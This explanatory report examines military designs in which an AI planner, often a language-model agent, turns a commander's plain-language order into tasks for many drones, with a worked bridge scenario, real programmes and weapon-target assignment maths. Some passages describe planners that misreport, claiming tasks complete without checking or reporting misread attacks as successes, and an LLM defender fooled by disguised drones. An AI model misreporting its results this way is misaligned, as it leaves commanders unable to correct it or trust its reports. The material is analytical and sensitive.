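# Military AI in which one capable planner tasks many simple autonomous weapons

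## What does it mean for an AI planner to task simple weapons?

Armed forces have flown unmanned aircraft for decades, mostly with a trained person at the controls of each one. A newer design puts an AI system between a commander and a group of machines. The commander states an aim, the AI system breaks it into jobs, and drones or other weapons carry them out. The AI system is the planner, though vendors and the Pentagon often call it an orchestrator. The drones and other weapons are effectors. They are "simple" in that each does a narrow task and sets no aims of its own.

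The attraction is largely that fewer trained operators would be needed. Breaking Defense (2026) described unmanned vehicles that need at least one trained operator to steer them through all but the most basic tasks. With an orchestrator, one service member without special training could in theory direct a group of them by text or voice. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which is running a prize contest for such software, wants it to accept orders the way commanders already give them, in plain language that covers effects, constraints, timing and priorities.

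In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander has a planner and 100 small drones. All of the drones carry cameras, and some also carry an explosive charge. At 05:30 she tells the planner to keep military vehicles off a bridge from 06:00 until noon so that the enemy cannot reinforce the town on the west bank. Civilians also use the bridge, and a school stands near its eastern end.

The clause about the town is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state she wants. Under the doctrine of mission command, she tells her subordinate, in this case software, what to achieve and why, and leaves it to decide how.

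### One order down, one report back

The planner must turn one sentence into a few hundred jobs. Suppose it divides the approach roads into stretches, puts a camera drone over each, holds the armed drones in reserve, schedules replacements for drones whose batteries run down, and marks a zone around the school where no drone may attack. It then sends each drone a task order, the message that gives an effector its job, place, time and limits. Drone 37's task order is to watch 400 metres of the eastern road until 06:40, report any vehicle, and return with a fifth of its battery left. The order contains nothing about the town or the enemy's reinforcements, and drone 37 couldn't use that information anyway.

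At 06:22 the software on drone 37 detects a truck. It sends back an image, a position and a score for how closely the shape matches a military type. The score is middling, so the planner moves drone 41 to get a view from the side, combines the two reports and classes the vehicle as an army supply truck. Depending on how much authority the commander has handed over, the planner either puts an attack request on her screen or sends the order directly to an armed drone. A camera drone films the result. The commander then receives one line of text, which summarises dozens of messages she has not seen: "Supply truck stopped 600 metres east of the bridge, 97 drones available."

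Command and control, or C2, covers all of this traffic, along with the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) puts the commander at the core of C2, and adds a method for delegating authority, a process (plan, prepare, execute, assess) and the supporting systems. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control* describes command as authority that flows down from the commander, and control as feedback that flows back up about the gap between the goal and the situation, so that the commander can adjust. In the bridge case, this feedback reaches the commander through the same software that chose the actions, so if the planner is wrong about the road, its report to the commander will be wrong too.

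Human staffs already do the planner's work. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes an air tasking cycle in which a staff takes the commander's intent, works out where to apply force, matches aircraft to targets, writes and distributes an order, monitors it and assesses the results. The order normally covers 24 hours and takes 72 to 96 hours to develop, so a headquarters usually has about five orders at different stages at once. Planning for a single bridge involves much the same steps on a much smaller scale, and an AI planner is meant to run them in seconds and repeat them whenever a truck appears.

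### The kill chain and the person's place in it

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The U.S. Air Force counts six:

- **Find:** a sensor detects something that may be a target.
- **Fix:** sensors confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to attack.
- **Track:** sensors follow it. If they lose it, the fix step, and perhaps the find step, starts again.
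- **Target:** staff choose the effect and the weapon, check the rules of engagement, the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval.
- **Engage:** the order to attack goes to the operator of the chosen weapon.
- **Assess:** sensors collect evidence of what the attack did.

Drone 37 carried out the find step and helped with the fix step. The school becomes relevant in the target step, which happens entirely off the drones and can take the longest because it has so many requirements to satisfy.

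The design departs most from existing practice at the engage step. Air Force doctrine calls for the weapon's operator to receive and understand the engagement order. For planned missions, that operator normally has the authority to engage, and may hold fire after noticing that the truck has turned into the schoolyard. A simple drone has no such operator, and its software can check only the conditions listed in the task order. Anything else an aircrew would have contributed in the last few seconds is lost unless the planner or the commander supplies it.

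People in this debate usually describe the commander's role as "in the loop", where a human must approve each action, or "on the loop", where a human watches and can stop it. If the commander has to press a key before each attack at the bridge, she is in the loop. If the planner attacks on its own while she follows along with a halt button, she is on it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials and others often refer to such a rule. The trend is towards more reliance on software. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows for a larger role for AI in designating targets.

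### What kind of software the planner is

The three-level picture doesn't require a language model. A conventional optimisation program can match 100 drones to 100 stretches of road. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) discusses Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control platform, which fuses sensor data, recommends actions and can task the machines connected to it. The paper notes that no public evidence shows Lattice is built around a language-model agent. Older software was limited because engineers had to anticipate every goal. They could program an alert for anything that crossed a perimeter, but a commander could not give the software a new goal halfway through an operation, such as finding a hostage.

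A language-model agent is the natural candidate for the planner because the orders are in plain language. Such an agent is a large language model connected to tools, and often to a memory. The model takes in the order and the current situation, writes a plan, and calls a tool, which might be a database query or a command to a drone. It then compares the result with the goal and repeats the process until it has met the goal or stops to ask a person. In one of Davidovic's examples, the order is to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent derives sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, and reorders them when a new radar track appears, without a person rewriting the list.

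Davidovic objects to this flexibility. An agent that derives its own sub-goals is restating the commander's intent, and the commander may never see the restatement. The model has to interpret even a coded rule about when to consult a human. The agent may also treat two trucks differently because of something it stored in memory an hour earlier, even though they look identical to the commander. She would then struggle to tell whether the agent had better information than she did or had made a mistake.

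One response is a memory wipe, which erases what a system stored during one task before it starts the next. A stateless component goes further and keeps nothing between jobs, so its output depends only on its current input. Drones are easier to make stateless than planners, because a planner running a six-hour operation has to remember where it has sent each drone.

### Three neighbouring designs

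A remotely piloted drone has a pilot who is not on board but actively controls it and makes the judgments. Flying 100 drones at once this way takes about 100 pilots, each with a working radio link, which limits how many drones can fly. Those pilots make their mistakes separately, whereas an AI planner with a faulty description of an enemy truck can put the same fault into every task order it sends. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many units fail together.

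In a self-organising swarm, the drones divide the work among themselves without a central system. One method is an auction, in which each drone broadcasts how much time or battery power it would need for a new job, and the drone with the lowest figure takes it. An enemy therefore cannot stop the swarm by destroying one central computer, but a supervisor also has no single place to read the plan. Designers could combine a swarm with a central planner, which would send one task order to a group of ten drones and leave them to divide it up. A swarm is still vulnerable to common-cause failure if all its members run the same software.

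A decision-support system recommends targets or plans to a person and does not itself direct weapons. Such systems are already widespread. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the US military uses Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform built around a digital map, in every one of its combatant commands. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a faster tool of the same general kind. Advice goes to a person and a task order goes to a machine, but there is little difference between them in software. Lattice does both, according to Davidovic, and a recommendation becomes a task order once someone connects it to a drone's command channel. If a commander approves every recommendation within two seconds, the system is arguably already tasking the weapons.

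### Autonomy by function, and what "simple" leaves open

Annett and Giordano (2025) argue in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that a system can have autonomy in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole. On this view, one should ask which of the bridge system's functions run without a person, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice, rather than whether the whole system is autonomous. Annett and Giordano would give software more latitude in collecting and sorting data, but would require immediate human approval for designating and attacking targets.

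The drones that struck Russian airfields in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 were autonomous in navigation but not in choosing targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that they could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and pick out possible targets with onboard computer vision, but people still selected the final target groups on their screens.

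The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) bases its main distinction, between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, on the same function. Once activated, an autonomous system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one may track a target, time the shot and home in by itself, as long as an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class of targets does not count as a specific group, and the directive defines an operator as a person.

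In the bridge example, "military vehicles" is a class, so at 05:30 the commander cannot have selected a particular truck that turns up at 06:22. If the planner selects the truck and she is only on the loop, no person has selected that target. The planner and its drones together then look like an autonomous weapon system, even though no single drone chooses anything. Just Security anticipates the same difficulty, because the autonomy may be in a network of connected platforms while the definitions apply to individual weapons.

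Calling the weapons simple can mean that their task is narrow, that their onboard model is small, that they keep no memory between jobs, or that they have no power to choose targets. A weapon can be simple in one of these ways but not in others. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters, which is a very narrow task, but it found its targets without an operator. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final call on each attack. A drone could also run a large vision model and still store nothing between jobs.

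The drones at the bridge are simple on all four counts, as long as each attack order names one vehicle. Suppose the planner instead orders an armed drone to attack any military vehicle on a stretch of road until 07:00. By wording the order this way, the planner lets the drone pick its own targets, even though the drone's hardware, small model and empty memory are unchanged.

At 08:15 an army ambulance drives towards the bridge, followed by an army truck carrying children away from the school. The commander would want the drones to spare both. Whether they do depends on how the planner has interpreted her sentence. This is a good reason to focus supervision on the planner, since people would have one system to test, log and halt instead of a hundred. Davidovic doubts that people could do this in real time without another AI tool to monitor the planner, and that tool would also have to interpret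 things. The planner also has only the drones' reports to go on, and it may classify the truck correctly but lose the radio link before it can call off an attack. Even if the planner makes the judgments, it is unclear whether supervising it is enough.

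## Which systems of this kind exist at the end of 2026?

The planner at the bridge is hypothetical, but several real systems resemble it in part. By December 2026 the Pentagon was running a competition to buy planners of this kind, and an American start-up had filmed its own version destroying a truck. Ukrainian units had used simpler software in combat that lets drones coordinate an attack a person has ordered. These cases are easy to confuse because a company's press release about a test can read much like a report on a weapon in service.

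### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

DIU launched its prize contest, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, on 13 January 2026. Its partners are the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that took over from Replicator. Replicator was a programme to buy thousands of small drones quickly, and it missed an important delivery goal in August 2025. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, buying drones was only part of the problem, because commanders can't spare a soldier to operate each one. Earlier Navy tests with groups of machines were modest. One used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another relied on choreographed manoeuvres.

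The contest offers up to $100 million, and DIU expects to make several awards. Companies had until 25 January to enter. The contest runs in short rounds called sprints, each on a harder part of the problem, and a company that fails one drops out. No company can join after the first sprint begins. DIU has promised that companies that perform well will move straight into follow-on contracts, so the contest is also a fast way to buy software.

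Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives two of the sample orders in the guidance for companies. One is for craft 1 to 5 to take up a formation, which conventional software could manage. The other is for the machines to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses a named line, which requires the software to interpret the word "threat". Neither order is as open as the one at the bridge, where the planner had to work out the whole sequence of jobs from a purpose. Breaking Defense nonetheless expected entrants to struggle with planning, because the software must coordinate different types of drone and revise the plan as information arrives, without freezing and asking the human what to do.

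Entrants' planners must also work over intermittent radio links, and may eventually have to run on hardware in the field without access to the cloud. They must show operators realistically which machines they can still reach, so that operators don't assume control they lack. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the challenge opened, also wanted the human always to understand clearly what the system was doing and why. That is difficult when links fail, because a display can show that ten drones are out of contact but can only estimate what they are doing.

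The sprints were supposed to run one after another over about six months. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results on completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The statement included no winners or test scores. Some AI companies have limited their own part in the contest. The challenge is so far good evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy, but only weak evidence that anyone can supply it.

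Five days before the launch, the Pentagon ran a related experiment under a programme called Swarm Forge. One drone led three expendable ones, which struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

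### Scout AI's Fury

In February 2026 Scout AI (2026), a start-up, released a film of a more ambitious test, in which its Fury software ran a ground vehicle and several drones from one plain-language order. The test used real hardware on open terrain in central California, where the company is based. It raises the same question of who chose the target.

TechSpot, drawing on reporting by Wired, described how the system works. Someone enters a command phrase into Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, plans the mission and delegates parts of it. Smaller models, with about 10 billion parameters each, run on the ground vehicle and the drones. Each smaller model acts as an agent and sends its own commands to the control software that does the driving or flying. In the test, the ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released its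 drones, which headed for an unarmed truck. One drone then detonated an explosive charge on impact.

According to Scout AI, the top model gives each machine its task in natural language. It also reads a vehicle's technical documentation and writes commands in the format that the vehicle's existing software accepts, so engineers don't have to modify the flight controller. This is attractive for a military with drones from many makers, but if the model misreads a manual, it could send a vehicle the wrong command. Flaherty's trade article *Swarm control* identifies the underlying technology as a vision-language-action model, which turns a written instruction and video of a robot's surroundings into commands for the robot.

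The accounts seem to disagree about the human's role. Scout AI wrote that Fury submits its plan for the commander's approval before executing it, and Flaherty repeats this. TechSpot reported that the system carried out the kill sequence without real-time human intervention, and that the drone had "computational clearance" to detonate. Defence Blog described the test as a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission" in *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare*.

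These accounts can all be true of the same test, since a commander could have approved the plan at the start and then watched the machines carry it through to the explosion. None of the accounts describes a person separately approving the strike. Scout AI says a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", but a person who only supervises is "on the loop", and the company's phrase could easily lead a reader to think that someone authorised the detonation.

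The value of approving the plan depends on what it specified. If it identified one particular truck, a person had selected the target and the drones only had to find it. If it gave a description and an area to search, the software selected the target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons treats the first kind of system as semi-autonomous and the second as autonomous. Scout AI wrote that Fury redirected its other machines once a drone had identified the target vehicle, but this doesn't show which kind of plan was approved, because a drone had to recognise the truck in either case. The distinction would matter a great deal on a road with six similar trucks, though it may hardly matter on a test range.

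Fury also fits poorly with the picture of one capable planner above many simple weapons, because the effectors in this test are agents too. The vehicles' models, with 10 billion parameters, are small next to the planner, but they also break orders into smaller ones. A supervisor who read only the top model's plan would miss any decisions those models made.

The demonstration is limited evidence that the system is reliable or secure. Scout AI filmed and described it, and its release covers one mission, a successful strike on a truck, with no count of failed attempts. The company told Wired that the system needed at least another year of development before deployment. Scout AI is a small firm, with 34 staff and $11 million in Pentagon contracts from its first year, according to Defence Blog. Its co-founder Collin Otis said that the software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement.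 Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs to deploy AI in defence to stay competitive, but he told Wired that it is hard to verify whether such models behave reliably and securely.

### Anduril's Lattice

Lattice is closer to ordinary military service. Anduril adapted it in 2023 for groups of robotic weapons. Anduril's Chris Brose argued in Defense One's *New Software Aims to Allow Fewer Troops to Manage More Drones* (2023) that the US military couldn't fully exploit drones until fewer people could control more of them. DIU now makes the same argument for its challenge.

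The US Army has since chosen Lattice as its fire-control platform for shooting down drones. Army Technology reported that the choice followed a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground, where the platform integrated a previously undisclosed sensor and effector within hours and made four successful live-fire intercepts. Four intercepts are limited evidence, though the quick integration is impressive if it can be repeated elsewhere. Shooting down drones is also one of the easier jobs to hand to software, because there is little time for a person to deliberate, the target has no crew, and the software doesn't need to understand a commander's purpose, as it would for a task like closing a bridge.

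In a statement carried by Unmanned Airspace, Anduril called for a common command-and-control "backbone" to which the military services could quickly add new counter-drone sensors and effectors. Common software would let a radar from one maker direct an interceptor from another, but a single flaw in it could make every unit that uses it fail at once.

The US Air Force has selected a version of Anduril's Lattice software for the next phase of its programme for uncrewed combat aircraft. According to Defence Industry Europe, Anduril said it had to get better at explaining why the software took particular actions during tests, and at making aircraft behave in ways that felt natural to military pilots.

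As Davidovic noted, no public evidence shows that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core. Anduril could connect a language model to it for particular jobs, but findings about how language models interpret orders apply much more directly to Fury than to Lattice. The purchases of Lattice also don't show that the US military already trusts a language model to direct weapons.

### Swarmer, and what armies use in combat

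In Ukraine, the start-up Swarmer offers software closer to the self-organising swarm. People choose the target, and the drones divide the attack among themselves. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a typical group as one reconnaissance drone and two bombers that may each carry up to 25 small bombs.

An operator, a planner and a navigator run the group. The operator sets a zone for the drones to search, looks at targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and orders strikes. The drones then schedule each bomber's action based on its distance from the target, remaining battery power and supply of bombs. They keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed. The operator can abort the mission, but can transmit to the drones only once a minute, in which time a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre. This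 limit is meant to make enemy interference harder.

This arrangement keeps the operator in the loop for each strike order but not for each bomb. Three people for three drones is no better than one pilot each, so it will save labour only if the same crew can run a much larger group. Swarmer has tested its software with up to 25 drones, was preparing a test with 100, and designed it for as many as 690. The combat record does not show how well one operator would judge targets for the larger groups the company plans.

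Accounts differ on how much the software has been used in combat. An officer whose unit used it told the Journal it had been used more than 100 times, while Robert Tollast writes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that Ukraine's forces have not used swarms on any meaningful scale. Both can be true because Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in a year, as Defense One reported, and a hundred missions by groups of three would involve only a tiny share of them. Tollast also reserves "swarm" for groups that react collectively to new situations without human involvement, and prefers "single operator, multi-platform" for present technology.

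The British government has announced more than it has demonstrated. Its Defence Investment Plan promises "operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". RUSI makes a good case for starting with a more modest system, in which one operator uses a mission-planning app to direct tens of long-range drones. Planning a large salvo would take less time, and the drones could turn back or change route on their own if jammed. The British Army has only several hundred trained tactical drone operators, so it has an obvious interest in enabling each one to do more.

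The number of machines one person can control has risen quickly. A 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and Tollast puts today's figure at 100. But steering 100 drones towards places someone has already chosen is much easier than deciding what each should attack. Tollast is also cautious about the popular image of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan, which sometimes rests on light shows. A computer programs every movement of a light show in advance, so the show is evidence that its makers can keep many drones in the air without collisions, but little evidence of how the drones would divide up an attack under fire.

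CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* places these developments in two layers. The lower layer consists of narrow functions on the drones themselves, such as automatic target recognition and help with navigation, which are already routine in Ukraine. The upper layer would combine intelligence, assign tasks and track hundreds or thousands of machines. CSIS expects it to make decisions across the whole kill chain "eventually". The planner at the bridge belongs to the upper layer, and Swarmer's software covers only a small part of its work.

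### The January 2026 strategy

The US military has decided to close that gap quickly. On 9 January 2026, four days before the orchestrator challenge opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It sets up seven flagship projects, each with one accountable leader and six months to produce a first demonstration. One is Swarm Forge, and another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That range includes both advising a staff and controlling an attack, and the strategy does not distinguish between them.

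Hegseth argued that military AI is a race and that the United States must accept "the risks of imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly is riskier. Alignment is the extent to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. Imperfect alignment is more serious in a planner than in an office tool that might write a bad memo, because the planner could send a hundred drones to do something its commander never wanted.

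He also told officials to get the newest commercial models to the troops within 30 days of public release. Newer models are generally more capable, and a force using last year's planner against an opponent with this year's may lose people as a result. But a commander learns over time which orders her planner tends to misread, and a replacement may misread different ones. Test results for the old model also don't automatically apply to the new one, and a month leaves little time to repeat the tests.

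The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that don't come from statute. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is departmental policy rather than statute, so the board may be able to waive some of its requirements.

The strategy also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic resisted such terms over autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled the company's contracts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Some members of Congress are also uneasy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* links new draft Senate legislation to the administration's changes in AI policy, but describes the legislation's passage as uncertain.

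### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Inside Government Contracts reported that the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for fiscal year 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million. The request is far larger than the $100 million prize. At the time of the request, in April 2026, Hegseth was planning a command for autonomous warfare under an existing one. By 30 September he wanted a full combatant command with a four-star commander.

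This Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it, and the Pentagon needs legislation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each armed service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability. It directs officials to confer with Congress by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January. If Congress fails to legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

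The command would be a natural customer for whatever the orchestrator challenge produces. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, is Project Agincourt's chief operating officer and also manages unmanned systems for the Pentagon. He promoted the orchestrator in the November statement.

Hegseth bases his case for the command on the war in Ukraine. He thinks its lesson is to adapt quickly, and that the Pentagon's usual procedures for buying weapons are too slow for that. The new command would combine procurement with operations, so that engineers could change a drone soon after troops found a fault in it. Ukraine has shown that cheap drones can matter a great deal, and few people would defend a purchasing system that delivers drones that are already out of date.

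Critics think the speed would weaken oversight. In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), an anonymous former Pentagon official predicts a financial "fiasco". Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, argues that the command's purpose is to cut out oversight by deploying untested autonomous weapons. Hegseth had suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible.

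That suggestion makes more sense for a drone than for a planner. If a drone's motor fails in the cold, the crew finds out the same day. A planner that slightly misinterprets its orders may produce attacks that look successful, and it will report them as successes, so troops could use it for months before anyone noticed the error.

Turse also objects to Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in the same speech. Palmer Luckey, one of its co-directors, co-founded Anduril, which sells Lattice to the military, and he will now help define the military's future needs. In April, a human rights expert argued in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that a force aiming only at maximum lethality cannot also protect civilians.

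Hegseth's argument about speed is the closest thing to an official answer to the complaint about oversight, but in it he doesn't explain who would check the planners. The Pentagon had not commented on the November memo when Vincent published it on 2 December. Some lawmakers have proposed their own four-star command and a reporting system. One expert told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the reporting system is meant to make Pentagon leaders legally responsible for telling Congress when an AI model operates outside legal bounds.

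## How does an objective become tasks for many weapons?

A planner that receives an order has to interpret it, build a picture of the situation, split the aim into sub-goals, match tasks to machines, send the task orders, and then monitor the results and replan. Only the matching is a well-defined mathematical problem, and conventional software already solves it well. The other steps produce the numbers used in the matching. A language model helps most with these other steps, because it can derive the numbers from a plain English sentence.

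### From the order to the drone

In the bridge example, the planner must interpret "military vehicles" and also decide such things as whether making a truck turn round is enough to meet the objective. Unless it asks the commander, she learns what it decided only from what the drones do.

Each drone's software classifies what its camera detects, and the planner decides which reports describe the same vehicle and how long a sighting stays useful. The planner also needs information that no drone can supply. In ASCEND, a mission planner built by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, one AI agent searches a knowledge base before another draws the flight path around no-fly zones. A language model's plans also depend on how software describes the scene to it. In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026), models planned valid driving routes when the map was a list of each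 point's neighbors. When given coordinates, they sometimes found shorter routes but were more likely to pick points off the map.

An enemy can also falsify the information a planner works from. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) simulated defenders run by language models and disguised the intruders as birds, using pictures of real drones built from taxidermied birds. Even the stronger of the two models dropped these intruders from pursuit in about 60% of its decisions. A one-sentence warning in the prompt cut that to at most 25%, but this helps only if someone anticipates the disguise.

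The planner then turns the aim into sub-goals without help from the drones. Splitting the work into layers seems to help language models a lot. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) describes a layered planner for teams of robots that succeeded on 84% of tasks, compared with 25% when a single model did everything. The layered version succeeded on only 60% of tasks with vague commands. It also took 173 seconds on average, and a truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers nearly two kilometres in that time.

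The planner can use a conventional solver to match tasks to weapons, but it needs data on what each machine can do. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of robot planning, describes a system called EMOS that gives a central planner numerical descriptions of each robot's body. EMOS completed 38% of simulated episodes with those descriptions and 24% without them. At the bridge, the planner would need data showing that drone 41 has 12 minutes of battery left and no explosive charge.

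A task order can leave a drone to decide only how to fly. In *PEACE* (2026), a language model writes the whole plan once, in a fixed format, and separate software checks every movement command before the drone acts on it. This format leaves a drone little to interpret, much less than the natural-language orders that Fury's smaller models receive.

Finally, the planner compares the drones' reports with the sub-goals and decides which tasks are finished and which need a new plan. The commander can still change the aim or call a halt. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) found in early trials that language models sometimes concluded a task was complete without checking the state of the drones. The researchers added software that detects this and prompts the model to check again.

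### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers have worked on the matching step since the 1950s under the name of weapon-target assignment. The textbook version, as Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, set it out, is to choose assignments that minimise

$$\sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

V is the value of target j, p is the probability that weapon i destroys it, and x is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. The product is the probability that the target survives every weapon sent at it. The formula multiplies that probability by the target's value and sums over all targets. Each weapon must go to exactly one target.

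Suppose the planner at the bridge has three armed drones, and two vehicles are approaching. Vehicle A is an armoured carrier, and vehicle B is a supply truck on the road past the school. Each drone has a 0.6 chance of destroying whichever vehicle it attacks, independently of the others. A vehicle therefore has a 0.4 chance of surviving one drone, 0.16 of surviving two and 0.064 of surviving three. The table gives the total for each way of dividing the drones, with the lowest figure in each column in bold. The last column adds a penalty of 0.5 for every drone sent at B, to represent the danger to the school.

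| Drones at A and B | A = 10, B = 4 | A = 10, B = 12 | A = 10, B = 12, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 4.64 | 12.64 | 12.64 |
| 2 and 1 | **3.20** | 6.40 | **6.90** |
| 1 and 2 | 4.64 | **5.92** | 6.92 |
| 0 and 3 | 10.26 | 10.77 | 12.27 |

With values of 10 for the carrier and 4 for the truck, the best plan sends two drones at the carrier and one at the truck. Raising the truck's value to 12 reverses the split, and the penalty reverses it again. Once each vehicle has one drone assigned to it, the third drone would take another 2.88 off the total at the truck (12 × 0.4 × 0.6) or 2.40 at the carrier (10 × 0.4 × 0.6). The third drone therefore goes to the carrier if the penalty is larger than the difference, 0.48.

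The vehicles, drones and road are the same in all three columns, so whoever sets the values and penalties largely decides which people the drones attack.

The person who sets these numbers can also misjudge their effect. A staff officer might choose a penalty of 1, see the second drone move away from the school, and conclude that the school is protected. But one drone would still attack the truck. The planner would leave the truck alone only if the penalty exceeded 6.24, which is 13 times the penalty needed to move the second drone. With no penalty, it would leave the truck alone only if the truck's value were below 1.6.

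The penalties researchers add to the textbook formula are often for the cost of weapons. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, add a penalty for each weapon used but have no term for harm to bystanders. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) treats the cost of firing as a second objective and looks for plans in which neither objective can improve without making the other worse. The same approach would suit civilian harm. With the truck at 12, the commander would see three plans that put zero, one or two drones near the school and leave totals of 12.64, 6.40 and 5.92. She could then make the trade-off herself, whereas a built-in penalty would give her only one plan. Choosing would take time at every attack, which she might not have.

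The calculation is rarely the bottleneck. The problem is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. But Pytlak and colleagues solved a test case with 400 weapons and 400 targets in about half a second on an ordinary desktop computer, and one with 10,000 of each in about three minutes.

They also simulated replanning. The planner assigned weapons for three time intervals, carried out only the first interval's assignments, checked which targets had survived, and planned again. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, this roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets compared with using every weapon at once. About 40 targets survived either way, but with replanning they were less valuable. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, replanning made almost no difference. The simulation assumed that the planner always knew whether a target was destroyed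 and that no new targets appeared. A planner at a real bridge can't count on either.

### When a language model supplies the values

In a conventional system, people decide in advance what each type of target is worth. Engineers who train a planner by trial and error set these values through the reward. The commander policy in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, earned points for kills and lost them for certain events. In both cases, someone wrote down numbers that a lawyer or commander can look up.

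A language model can produce the numbers during the operation, so no one has to foresee every kind of vehicle. At the bridge, it might infer from the order that the commander wants to stop the enemy reinforcing the town, and that supplies therefore matter almost as much as soldiers, and rate the truck at 12. On another run, or with the order worded slightly differently, it might rate the same truck at 9. Either value is defensible, but in the toy case the second drone switches vehicles when the truck's value passes 10, so a small difference in interpretation changes which crew faces two drones.

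If the model writes the values down and a solver does the matching, people can inspect the values, compare them with earlier ones and set upper limits. If the model outputs the assignment directly, there is no list of values to inspect. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey, comes close to recommending the first approach. It finds a language model most defensible when the model interprets missions and calls solvers, and leaves flight control to other software.

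Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, tested direct assignment at the German Aerospace Center. They simulated ten interceptors defending three sites against ten incoming targets. At each decision point, the software gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the distances, closing speeds, time until each target reached its site, threat levels, site priorities and previous assignment. The model replied with ten numbers, each identifying the target for one interceptor. Software checked the reply and asked again if it was malformed, and a conventional solver took over after repeated errors. Between decisions, an ordinary guidance law steered the interceptors.

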